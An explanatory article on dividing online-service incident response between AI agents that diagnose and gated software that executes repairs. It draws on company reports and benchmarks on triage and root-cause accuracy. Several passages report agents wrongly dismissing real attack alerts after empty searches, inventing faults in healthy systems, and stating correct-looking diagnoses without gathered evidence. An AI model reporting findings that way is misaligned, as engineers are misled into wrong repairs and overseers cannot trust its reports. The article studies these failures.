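# Dividing incident response between AI diagnosis and controlled execution

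## What work does an incident involve, and where can it be split?

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of an online service that needs a response. For example, shoppers cannot pay or messages arrive an hour late. Incident response is the work of getting the service running properly again. Companies that run such services keep an engineer on call, who must answer alerts at any hour of their shift. The engineer works out whether an alert is real, looks for the cause, chooses a repair and carries it out, often with colleagues from several teams.

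Software has long done part of this work under the name AIOps, the use of machine learning in IT operations. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three generations of these tools. The earliest turned system readings into anomaly scores. Later ones added a map of dependencies between services to rank likely causes, but most still ran the same steps every time. The newest use a large language model to choose what to look at next based on the latest results. If connected to the right tools, the model can also restart a server or undo a release. Reading a graph barely affects the service, but a mistaken change can deepen the outage, so engineers have to decide how much of the work to hand over.

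### An invented incident, from alert to closure

In this invented incident, an online shop has a checkout service that takes payments and writes orders to a database. Opening a database connection is slow, so each copy of the service keeps a pool of open connections, and every request borrows one and returns it. At 17:50 on a Friday, an engineer deploys a configuration change that mistakenly lowers the pool's maximum from 200 connections to 20. That is enough for the afternoon's traffic, but a few minutes later the evening's shoppers arrive and all the connections are in use. New requests wait for a free connection and time out after 30 seconds. By 18:05, a third of checkout attempts fail.

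The on-call engineer's phone receives four alerts. Three are about checkout errors, slow payments and a growing backlog of unconfirmed orders, and the fourth is about a disk filling up on a search server. The alerts come from rules that check the system's telemetry, which consists of metrics, logs and request traces. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as an error rate. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. A trace records the path of a single request through every service it touches and the time spent in each.

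The engineer's first job is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is real, which alerts belong together, how serious the problem is and who should handle it. Here that takes a minute. Customers plainly cannot pay, the three checkout alerts belong together, the disk is a separate, minor problem, and someone from the checkout team should join. Alerts can be much harder to sort. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that keeps injecting faults into live test applications, with about six active at a time. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts fitted more than one active fault.

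The next step is diagnosis, which means forming and testing hypotheses about what caused the incident (many papers call it root cause analysis). The engineer might start with two hypotheses that Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* uses as an example, that the network between the application and the database has failed or that the database is refusing connections. Logging in with the application's own credentials tests the database hypothesis. A ping, which is a simple signal that the other machine should answer, tests the network, although a ping from the engineer's own desk could mislead if a firewall admits only the application's machine. Both tests succeed, which rules out both hypotheses. The traces then show requests waiting 30 seconds before their database query starts, the pool metric stays at 20 out of 20, and the list of recent changes includes the 17:50 deployment. Google recommends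 that list as a place to start, reasoning that a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it.

More than one of the shop's runbooks (written or scripted procedures for known kinds of incident) could apply. Restarting the service would clear the queue, but it would fill again within minutes. Starting more copies would add 20 connections per copy and increase the bill. Rolling back the configuration to the previous version would remove the cause. Zhao and colleagues work through a similar choice, in which a new release of a payment service accumulates objects in memory. A restart may reduce latency for a while, but only a rollback removes the fault.

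At 18:31 the engineer rolls back. This rollback is the repair, a change to the running system meant to end an incident or limit its harm. Papers also call a repair mitigation or remediation. The engineer then verifies the repair by watching the error rate fall and the backlog of orders drain, because a command can succeed without the service recovering. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of real incident responses, counts a response as complete only once the responders have verified the mitigation. In one of its cases, the check misled a responder who had started a rollback, because bad data that remained in a cache made the previous version look defective too. The responder was not confident enough to ignore the errors and abandoned the rollback.

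The shop's backlog clears by 18:50. The team later writes a postmortem, an account of what failed and why, and adds a check that rejects any pool limit below 100. Then it closes the incident.

### Restoring service before finding the cause

The shop's engineer found the cause before repairing it, but practitioners often do the reverse. The engineer could have rolled back at 18:08, knowing only that somebody had changed something a quarter of an hour before the errors began. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Dear researchers* that incident response aims to restore a healthy system as quickly as possible, so engineers undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging, where the aim is to find the source of a problem and fix it for good. Google likewise advises its engineers to resist hunting for the root cause during a major outage and first divert traffic, drop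 some of it or switch off subsystems, while saving the logs for later.

Some repairs suit this approach because they work against many kinds of failure. An article that O'Reilly published with Google calls them generic mitigations. Besides rollback, they include moving traffic away from a broken region, adding capacity, blocking an abusive user and running the service in a reduced form. Responders can use these without fully understanding the outage, but they still need some understanding of it. For example, moving traffic to another region achieves little if a new release is causing the errors and reaches that region half an hour later.

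Engineers can restore a service before they find out why it failed. *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) describes such a case at the social network Bluesky, which also resembles the invented incident. A new internal service sometimes asked for 15,000 to 20,000 posts in a single request. The code that handled these requests lacked the usual limit on parallel work, so it opened so many connections to a cache that it used up the machine's ports, the numbered endpoints that connections need. The program also tried to log every failure, and millions of attempted log lines a second strained it so much that it repeatedly ran out of memory and crashed. Restarting it made things worse because the old connections still occupied the ports. On Monday, when about half the users had intermittent outages for some eight hours, the engineers broke the cycle by spreading the connections over many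 local addresses, which made more ports available. They found the missing limit on Wednesday and removed the temporary fix.

Incidents often follow a recent change that responders could undo. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents. Rollback is less common than that figure might suggest, at least in the services other researchers have examined. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that rollbacks made up 15.2% of mitigations, including 6.3 percentage points for configuration rollbacks alone. Configuration fixes made up another 13.0%, and some of these only raised a limit to buy time. *Failures and Fixes* found that after a faulty deployment, responders deployed a fix slightly more often than they rolled back. A rollback can remove good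 changes along with the bad one.

### How an agent works on an incident

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next call. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with predefined workflows, which suit tasks whose steps the developers know in advance.

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it supplies the alert and a list of tools. The model's output names one tool and the values to fill in, and the program runs that tool and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and produces another call. For the checkout incident, the calls might fetch the error rate for the past hour, search the logs for timeouts, open one slow trace, read the pool metric and list the changes since 17:00. If the pool metric had looked normal, the agent could have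 checked the network instead, whereas a fixed script would have continued to its next line. The loop ends when the agent returns a diagnosis, hands over to a person or runs out of time.

An agent's tools determine whether it can only inspect a service (read access) or also change it (write access). *SRE-Marathon* gives its agents 19 tools of both kinds. The read-only tools expose alerts, metrics, logs, traces, the map of services and the deployed source code. Others can restart a service, scale it, roll it back, change its configuration or patch its code. A separate layer of software checks the target of every change and caps the number of changes in each round. The benchmark starts the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work, and the faults continue throughout.

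In Zhao and colleagues' formal description of the loop, the agent selects a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop at each step. It bases this choice on its current candidate causes, everything it has observed, the dependency map, its stored knowledge, its tools and its permissions. When it selects an action, it must choose from the set it may take at that moment without a new human decision. Evidence that narrows the list of causes cannot add actions to that set.

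Diagnosing a system can involve changing it as well as reading from it. Google's engineers sometimes make a controlled change and watch what happens, but Google warns that such tests have side effects. For example, switching on detailed logging can worsen the delay that an engineer is trying to explain. Bluesky's outage supports this warning, since logging helped to bring the service down. An agent with "diagnostic" tools may therefore have some write access that nobody has accounted for.

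### Three places to draw the line

Engineers in other fields were deciding how to share work with machines well before language models existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed judging a design first by its effect on human performance, then by criteria such as how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions are.

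Incident tasks fit the four stages fairly well.

| Stage | Incident task | In the invented incident | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Gathering alerts and telemetry | Error rate, logs, traces, list of changes | Read |
| Analysing information | Triage and diagnosis | Grouping three alerts; finding the pool limit | Read, sometimes tests |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing a runbook or repair | Rollback, over a restart or more copies | Read |
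| Implementing the decision | Repair | Restoring the earlier configuration | Write |

Verification has no row because it starts the cycle again, with the engineer gathering and analysing fresh telemetry. Triage also involves small decisions, such as whom to wake.

At some point in this sequence, the model's work can end and controlled execution can begin. Controlled execution means carrying out a repair through fixed software that checks it, limits it and can stop it or, where possible, reverse it. If that point comes after diagnosis, the model needs only read access. It reports that the pool limit dropped to 20 at 17:50, and the engineer decides on the rollback and starts it.

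If the split comes after the choice of repair, the model also chooses the runbook and fills in the details, including the service and the configuration version to restore. A person accepts or rejects this proposal at an approval gate, and fixed software carries it out if it is accepted. The engineer now reviews a proposed repair instead of working one out, and the agent still cannot change anything by itself.

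A team could also divide the repairs themselves into reversible and irreversible ones. The agent could then trigger a configuration rollback without asking, since another deployment would bring the newer version back. Deleting the unconfirmed orders would need a person, because no one could restore them without a copy. Sorting actions this way can be harder than it looks. A restart can cut off payments in progress even though it seems harmless, and the cache in *Failures and Fixes* stayed bad after the responder had begun to restore the old version.

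Zhao and colleagues grade systems on a similar scale, by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. A copilot recommends, a read-only investigator runs its own queries, and a supervised operator carries out a limited action that a person has approved. A system at the highest level may execute reversible actions that people have approved in advance, with a kill switch to stop it. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 were copilots and six were read-only investigators. Only two had write access, both within tight limits, and no controlled comparison in production had yet shown that either improved recovery.

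### What a wrong diagnosis costs

An agent with only read access can still cause harm by making a wrong diagnosis. The outage of 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, shows what a wrong diagnosis can do even when people make it. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) reports that a change to database permissions at 11:05 made a query return duplicate rows. A configuration file built from that query doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and the first customer errors appeared at 11:28. The query ran every five minutes on a partly updated database cluster, so it sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, much as it might under attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on someone else's infrastructure, also went down.

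From 11:32 to 13:05 the team investigated a storage service that the fault had affected, and tried to restore it by manipulating traffic and limiting accounts. A bypass at 13:05 reduced the harm. By 13:37 the team was confident that the configuration file was the trigger and focused on restoring an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The initial misdiagnosis delayed the recovery and determined which repairs the team tried. Bluesky also misread network data during an outage, and its status page publicly attributed the problem to an outside provider that had nothing to do with it.

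Hochstein, writing in June 2026, describes AI diagnosis tools as one more signal for the engineer to weigh. They sometimes find the problem and are sometimes far off, and their output gives little indication of which. If a model had wrongly blamed an overloaded database in the checkout incident, the engineer might well have restarted the database, cutting the few connections that still worked and leaving the limit at 20. The model's error would then have affected the service even though only the engineer had write access.

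## How much does a model help with triage?

An error in triage can mean that nobody starts work on an incident, whereas a wrong diagnosis misleads people who are already working on it. Triage consists of several jobs, and the benefit of a model and the harm from its mistakes vary between them.

| Part of triage | What a model can do | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering first evidence | Search logs, metrics and recent changes | The engineer starts from a false lead |
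| Briefing latecomers | Summarise what is known so far | Several people act on the same mistake |
| Grouping alerts | Match alerts that belong to one problem | A duplicate ticket, or a second problem hidden inside the first |
| Routing | Propose the responsible team | Delay while the wrong team looks |
| Judging severity | Estimate how badly users are affected | A needless call at night, or a late start |
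| Dismissing false alerts | Close alerts that need no response | An outage that nobody works on |

### Gathering first evidence at Amazon

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Somarouthu's team runs the servers that pass users' requests to language models. The team built the agent with Kiro, so it is describing a product it sells.

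At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because one model's responses were stalling midway. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and an AI agent added a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The agent reported that the fault affected customers, showed which explanations it had ruled out and recommended a next step. Two possible causes remained, a production bug and capacity scaling, and the on-call engineer had to decide which to pursue.

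A program watches the ticket queue and starts one agent session per ticket. The team has written its knowledge into 107 playbooks, each a text file for one situation. A session starts with only an index of the playbooks and loads a full one when the ticket matches it. Loading them all at once fails at about the tenth playbook, because instructions for alarms that have not fired use up the limited amount of text the model can process. The strongest available model leads the investigation while cheaper ones run searches in parallel. For ambiguous judgements, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

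The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and its sessions have read-only credentials by default, so a badly chosen search does little more than waste time. But about one call in 32 does something else, and one misleading post on a ticket can do more harm than hundreds of useless searches.

The agent seems most useful when a search is simple but long. A week before the night alarm, another new model appeared to be short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers. It then checked whether the groups had uneven quotas, which exposed a bug in a system that the service depends on. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

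When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction once and adds it to every later session. The agent also fixes the document that misled it. Condensed versions of closed tickets go into an archive that the agent searches first in later sessions. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or an addition to an old one, and people review it.

This memory can spread errors too. The software that captured lessons once saved whatever text was pending when a session ended, so interrupted sessions stored raw ticket comments as lessons, and later sessions relied on them. The team now checks the format of each lesson before saving it and prunes the store every night. In another case, one outdated line in a reference document led to mistakes in several tickets before a person noticed.

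Somarouthu also admits that confident half-answers harmed the team more than wrong answers did. Requiring the agent to test competing hypotheses before concluding anything helped more than any model upgrade. The agent may draft a code change for review without asking, but only humans may resolve a ticket or change its severity. Either action can take people's attention away from a live problem.

In a representative month, the agent completed about 250 investigations at a median of 13.6 minutes each. Somarouthu does not report how many diagnoses were wrong or how many incidents the agent missed, and does not compare the agent's results with those of engineers working without it.

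### How much time agents save

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for failures in the company's own build-and-test system, which checks code changes before release. Anthropic sells this product too. In one example, a colleague reported at 10 pm that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that changes how software behaves without a new release) that had been turned on that morning. The colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

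Claude starts each investigation by reading a log of past incidents, then sends subagents to check several data sources at once. Its first analysis comes a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the quickest cases it identifies the cause within four minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is not always right the first time, but does not report how often it is wrong. The only comparison with earlier practice is an engineer's recollection of hour-long investigations.

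*Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026), a study at Adobe, tracked an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, through 250 alerts over twelve weeks and compared it with on-call engineers and a central support team. The agent took 2.3 minutes on average to produce a usable diagnosis, whereas the engineers had taken 18.4 minutes and the support team 33.2. It located the fault correctly in 88.4% of cases, against 82.4% for the engineers and 55.6% for the support team.

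The engineers' figures come from similar alerts handled before the agent was introduced. No group of engineers handled alerts alongside it, so a change in the mix of alerts could explain part of the difference. The agent's lead in accuracy amounts to 15 alerts in 250, which could plausibly be due to chance, though the time saved is much less likely to be.

Some of that saving probably comes from automating repetitive work. One Adobe alert, about badly formatted web content, fired 72 times in twelve weeks. Each time, someone had to find the item in the logs, identify its variant and language, and run a script to locate the error. The agent did this in 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 13.3 for engineers.

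### Briefing people who join late

A model that has collected the evidence can also write it up for others. Anthropic's agent combines reports from incident channels with build statistics in a public bulletin, so engineers elsewhere in the company can decide whether to hold back their changes. It also writes daily and weekly handover summaries. The team had to revise the bulletin's format several times before people found it readable.

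Kiro's agent at first posted its full working in threads that customers could read. The posts were accurate but too long, so the agent now posts a short message in the thread and puts the details in a separate log. Neither team reports whether people who join an incident late understand it sooner. Readers need a way to check a briefing, because any mistake in it reaches all of them. Kiro's agent links every claim it posts to the query that produced it.

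### Grouping alerts

Ordinary rules can do much of the alert grouping. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, methods linked between 9% and 78% of faults to a relevant alert, and the best one used a rule engine for the grouping. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a similar division of work for large cloud systems. One module removes noise, and a language model then processes the remaining critical alerts from each one-minute window, classifies them by whether they need action and summarises them.

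*Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) explains why the software company LaunchDarkly needed such rules. The company uses three agents to turn an alert into a proposed code change. The first investigates the alert and, if it judges the problem real and actionable with at least medium confidence, opens a ticket with a repair plan. The second rechecks the evidence and can rewrite or reject the plan. The third writes the code and asks the on-call engineer to review it. Without a safeguard, five alerts about the same error would have produced five plans and five nearly identical changes.

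To catch duplicates, LaunchDarkly builds a key from the stable parts of a failure, such as the service, the monitor's name and the error message without its variable details. Two alerts about the same failure should receive the same key. The system checks for duplicates before it opens a ticket, when the second agent reviews the plan, and before it submits the code.

The system handles a match according to how the earlier ticket ended. It leaves the ticket closed if a person declined the work, and escalates if the error came back after a fix went out. Tickets that an agent gave up on go into a separate "waiting" column, because filing them as declined would suppress the next occurrence even though nobody had looked at the first. Merging too little creates extra tickets, and merging too much can hide an incident. Salem gives no figures for either problem.

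### Routing and severity

Sending an incident to the wrong team delays the repair, but the mistake usually becomes clear when that team passes the incident on. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) examined 20 Microsoft services. Depending on the service, engineers reassigned between 4% and 92% of incidents at least once. On average, reassignment made routing take about ten times as long.

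Microsoft researchers later applied language models to triage. *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that filtered out unimportant log lines and used a model to extract keywords. The system ran on several Microsoft cloud services for more than six months, and the researchers report better accuracy and faster mitigation.

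*Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives each candidate team its own agent, which queries that team's monitoring data. The agents then vote on which team should take the incident. In a test on past incidents, the system chose the right team on the first attempt 54.7% of the time and within five attempts 91.7% of the time. Without the monitoring data, the five-attempt figure fell to 65.8%, so much of the benefit came from evidence that was not in the original report.

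In live use on six services, the first choice was right for 64% to 97% of incidents. The time until the right team engaged fell by 18% to 91%, but Yu and colleagues compared the three months before deployment with the three months after, so other changes during that time may have contributed. On the service with the lowest accuracy, monitoring tools wrote incident descriptions from templates, which gave the agents little context.

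Severity determines how many people respond and whether anyone has to wake up. Microsoft rates severity from 0, the most severe, to 4, based on the potential effect on users. Kiro's team lets only people change severity, while Anthropic's agent decides whether an alert can wait until morning, using criteria that engineers wrote.

In Anthropic's example of such a rule, the agent pages the engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes, unless this happens during a known deployment window. The exception avoids needless pages, since deployments often cause brief errors, but it could also have prevented a page for the invented checkout incident, which began with a deployment. Neither team reports how often its agent judges urgency correctly.

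### Dismissing false alerts

A duplicate ticket wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but if a model had dismissed the three checkout alerts as a brief evening spike, a third of payments would have kept failing until customers complained. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for security agents, also treats a wrong dismissal as worse than a false alarm, because a missed attack leaves the attacker in the system while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. It adds that false alarms tend to come from caution, while wrong dismissals more often come from shallow investigation or invented facts.

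The most detailed measurements also come from security. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst. Agents built to five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

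Empty search results were a large part of the problem. One approach, which chose each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Four of the five approaches also found less evidence, on average, before dismissing an alert than before passing it on.

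Asking the agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. In one approach, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Operations teams can have the same problem. At Adobe, limits on the log system slow the agent's searches when many alerts arrive, and in rare cases the agent retrieves no logs. LaunchDarkly's agents stop with "insufficient evidence" when they cannot reach the details of a failed test, which is safer than closing the alert. However, LaunchDarkly's second agent offers little protection against wrong dismissals, because it reviews an alert only if the first agent has opened a ticket for it.

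Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that makes alerts harder to dismiss. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Since 18.0% of all alerts were part of the attack, few of those sent to analysts were false alarms.

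These results may not carry over to other settings. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that passed on everything from those two rules would have beaten even the improved system. The alerts also came from a single attack campaign, and an analyst who saw some of them might have discovered the rest. Outages are usually harder to overlook than attacks, because they tend to set off more alerts and customers complain. Still, an operations team can test its own agent for one specific weakness, the reliance on empty searches.

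A model can also avoid false alarms by detecting almost no faults. *Cloud Microservices*, a study by Souza and Colaço Júnior from the Federal University of Sergipe in Brazil, tested four older Gemini Flash models at two settings each. In one of three scenarios, the agent received a false report of a problem in a healthy system. Depending on the model and setting, agents invented a fault in none to all of 15 runs.

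The best configuration correctly diagnosed 19 of the 30 runs with a real fault and reported a fault in two of the 15 healthy runs, for an overall success rate of 71.1%. The configuration that raised no false alarms correctly diagnosed only one of the 30 faulty runs, judging by its overall score. A team therefore needs to measure false alarms and missed faults together. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few scenarios and a single engineer validated the answers.

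### Counting missed incidents

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide missed incidents when most alerts are harmless. In the security test, the best of the five common approaches dismissed 91 attack alerts along with about 1,020 harmless ones. About 92% of its dismissals were correct, even though it missed two-fifths of the attack alerts. If real problems were rarer, the share of correct dismissals would be even higher at the same miss rate.

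An agent can also get worse without anyone noticing. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes a new feature in an incident agent at the monitoring company Datadog. The feature improved the kind of investigation the team had been testing, but other investigations got worse and no test failed.

A team can estimate how many incidents an agent misses by asking engineers to investigate a random sample of the alerts it dismissed. The team can also replay old alerts whose outcomes are known, including some from real incidents that looked minor at first. Somarouthu, Anthropic, Salem and Bharadwaj and Tu do not report a count of missed incidents.

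## How often does a model find the true cause?

Recent scores for language models on diagnosis tests range from about 35% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests, which use different systems, require different kinds of answer and mark answers by different rules. A model can also name the right cause without having checked it, which gives an engineer little evidence for choosing a repair.

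### A diagnosis step by step

TrainTicket is a demonstration booking application with 41 small services, and researchers often break it on purpose to test diagnosis tools. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fault, which makes a shared database reject all writes. The agent learns only that payments are failing and must trace the failure to the database.

It might first collect recent alerts, the payment service's logs and a list of the services that payments depend on. That list includes the order service, so reading its logs next makes sense. At this point there are several hypotheses: the payment code may have a bug, the order service may have crashed, or the database may be unreachable or rejecting writes.

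A query is useful if its result depends on which hypothesis is true. A connection test would fail if the database were unreachable and succeed if it were only refusing writes. Checking the payment error rate again would give the same result in both cases. If the order service's logs show rejected writes and the connection test succeeds, the only remaining hypothesis is that the database is read-only.

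The agent then ranks its hypotheses and reports them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) required three hypotheses from each agent, each giving the faulty component, the type of fault, the path the fault took to the component that raised an alert, and a justification. An engineer can check each step in such a report.

Agents differ in how much of the diagnosis the model does itself. In the reference agent for OpenRCA, a benchmark that supplies raw telemetry, a planner instructs a second component, which writes and runs Python code to search the data. *EviRCA* (2026) criticises this method as costly and unstable because the model has to process large volumes of data over many steps. It instead uses fixed code to detect and extract the anomalies, and leaves only the final reasoning to the model.

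### Why distant causes are hard to find

The faulty database is two steps away from the service that customers complain about. Each service mostly records its own events, so the payment service logs a failed call and the order service logs a rejected write. The agent needs evidence for every step, and a mistake at one step can misdirect the rest of the search.

A fault in a shared database can also cause errors in the other services that use it, so the service with the most errors may not be the source. On TrainTicket, Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes identified the services that reported database errors as the cause, instead of the database. One model, Qwen3.5-Plus, identified the right type of fault in 79% of cases but the right component in only 67%.

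*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 faults from RCABench, a benchmark that also uses TrainTicket. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, found the faulty service in 89.5% of cases when that service was two steps from the one that raised the alarm, but in 57.1% when it was five steps away.

A stronger model largely avoided this decline. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a research agent called ThinkDepth.ai scored between 85.7% and 96.8% at every distance from two to five steps. Judging by the percentages, only 21 cases had five steps, so those results are rough. At four steps, which had more cases, Sonnet scored 96.8% and Qwen 66.0% in the same agent.

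Faults can also be hard to diagnose because services still appear healthy. This could happen in the hardest TrainTicket cases in *Cloud-OpsBench*, where the researchers slowed the network or overloaded a processor. GPT-5 diagnosed 89% of the medium-difficulty faults on TrainTicket but none of the hard ones, of which the best model diagnosed 29%.

### Early attempts

The first language-model systems for diagnosis relied heavily on written records of past incidents. Riddell and colleagues cite Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models on these records, and RCACopilot (2024), which put past incidents into the prompt and used procedures for specific kinds of incident. Roy and colleagues (2024) gave an agent tools to look up details of the current incident and similar earlier ones. These approaches often gave the model only a summary of the system, which could leave out how its components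 affected each other.

Agents scored low in early tests that required them to investigate a system themselves. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its site reliability scenarios. Scores have been higher on later benchmarks, but those used different tasks as well as different models, so the scores alone do not show how much agents have improved.

### What counts as a correct diagnosis

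Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) adapts that benchmark for newer models. It has 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs services across a group of machines. The agent has up to 100 turns to search saved alerts, logs, metrics and traces using shell commands. In one incident, users' requests to a shop's front end fail because a network policy blocks its ports, and the agent has to name that policy.

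Some incidents have more than one cause, and an agent that misses any of them scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the number of true causes divided by the number of components it named. For an incident with two causes, an agent that names both, plus two components that weren't causes, scores 0.5. The final figure is an average over three attempts at each incident.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Newer models may well do better. Opus found every cause at least 47% of the time, and possibly more often, since a model that always found every cause but also named one component that wasn't a cause in each single-cause incident would score only 50%.

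Longer investigations did not bring higher scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that investigate too much tend to also name related symptoms, or the software that injected the fault, as causes. A production outage usually involves no such software, so part of the penalty for these extra answers comes from the test's design.

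OpenRCA has 335 cases and a stricter marking rule. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the benchmark uses a fixed list of fault reasons and allows some tolerance in the fault's start time. An answer earns one point if every part matches and zero otherwise. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard lists only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 34.9%.

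For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang and colleagues caused each fault on a live cluster, checked that the intended symptoms appeared, and recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. Agents query these recordings, so every model investigates the same incidents. The current version has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. Agents choose one component and one fault type from lists, and both must be right.

The researchers tested 11 models in the same simple agent loop. Some, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the newest. GLM-5.1 scored highest on OnlineBoutique, a demonstration shop with 11 services, at 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on TrainTicket, at 68%. Finding the faulty component was often easier than explaining what was wrong with it. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases and the right fault type in 69%.

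For Lu and colleagues' main measure, agents had to identify only the faulty service. With Qwen3.5-Plus, three general-purpose agents scored between 77.6% and 79.6%, while five agents designed for diagnosis scored between 42.6% and 53.4%. The general-purpose agents could keep querying the telemetry as they learned more, whereas several of the specialised ones followed a more limited procedure. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai, one of the general-purpose agents, raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0% and the cost per case from $0.21 to $4.64.

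The marking rules can give opposite results for the same answer. For example, an agent might correctly identify the TrainTicket database as the source of the fault but report that it has run out of connections, when it is actually refusing writes.

| Test | What the agent must name | Best model's score | Mark for the right database but wrong fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Every responsible component, without extras | 47% | Full |
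| OpenRCA | All the requested details of the cause | 34.9% | Zero if the case asks for the fault |
| Cloud-OpsBench | One component and its fault type | 78% and 68% on its two applications | Zero |
| RCABench, as Lu and colleagues used it | One faulty service | 90.0% | Full |

The same model can score very differently on different tests. GLM-5.1 scored 78% on OnlineBoutique, 53% on TrainTicket and 40% on ITBench-AA. A team therefore has to test a model on the team's own incidents to know how well it would do on them.

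### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause because a familiar error message suggests it, without checking that the cause is present. To detect this, Wang and colleagues specified which facts an agent must observe to justify each diagnosis.

In one case, OnlineBoutique's currency service has no working copies to send requests to. Kubernetes finds the copies by their labels, and the service is looking for a label, "env=production", that its copies lack. To establish this, an agent has to see that the service has no destinations (fact M1), which labels it requires (M2) and which labels the copies have (M3). A configuration file that shows both sets of labels (M4) can replace M2 and M3. The researchers write this as:

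M1 AND [M4 OR (M2 AND M3)]

An agent that observes only M1 and M2 has completed half of the part in square brackets. Its coverage is 0.75, the average of 1 for M1 and 0.5 for the bracketed part. The evidence is still incomplete because the agent never saw the copies' labels, so it could not know that they did not match.

GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis in 68% of cases on each application, but collected complete evidence in only 39% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 40% on TrainTicket. It was right without complete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases, nearly half of its correct diagnoses there, and in 29.4% of TrainTicket cases.

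The researchers also checked whether their evidence rules were too strict. They read 100 investigations in which one of three models had reached the right answer without the required evidence. In 73, the model had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. In another 22, the evidence still fitted other explanations. Only five had established the cause by a valid route that the rules had missed.

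Confidence may have been justified for some of the 73 agents, since an error message can point strongly to one fault. But the agents chose from a list of possible fault types, which makes it easier to guess well than it would be in production.

A fact missing from a diagnosis can matter when someone has to repair the system. In one TrainTicket case, the agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong database port. It had confirmed that port 34001 was unreachable but had not looked up the port the database was using, 3306, which an engineer would need to correct the configuration. In another case, the agent blamed a deliberate delay in the code without opening it. The code contained a three-second pause.

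Changing the software around the model made a large difference. With GLM-5.1 on TrainTicket, the simple loop collected complete evidence in 38% of cases and diagnosed 55% correctly. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the same model, raised these figures to 81% and 67%, but used about 60% more text per case. The gap between 81% and 67% means that in at least 14% of cases, Codex collected complete evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong.

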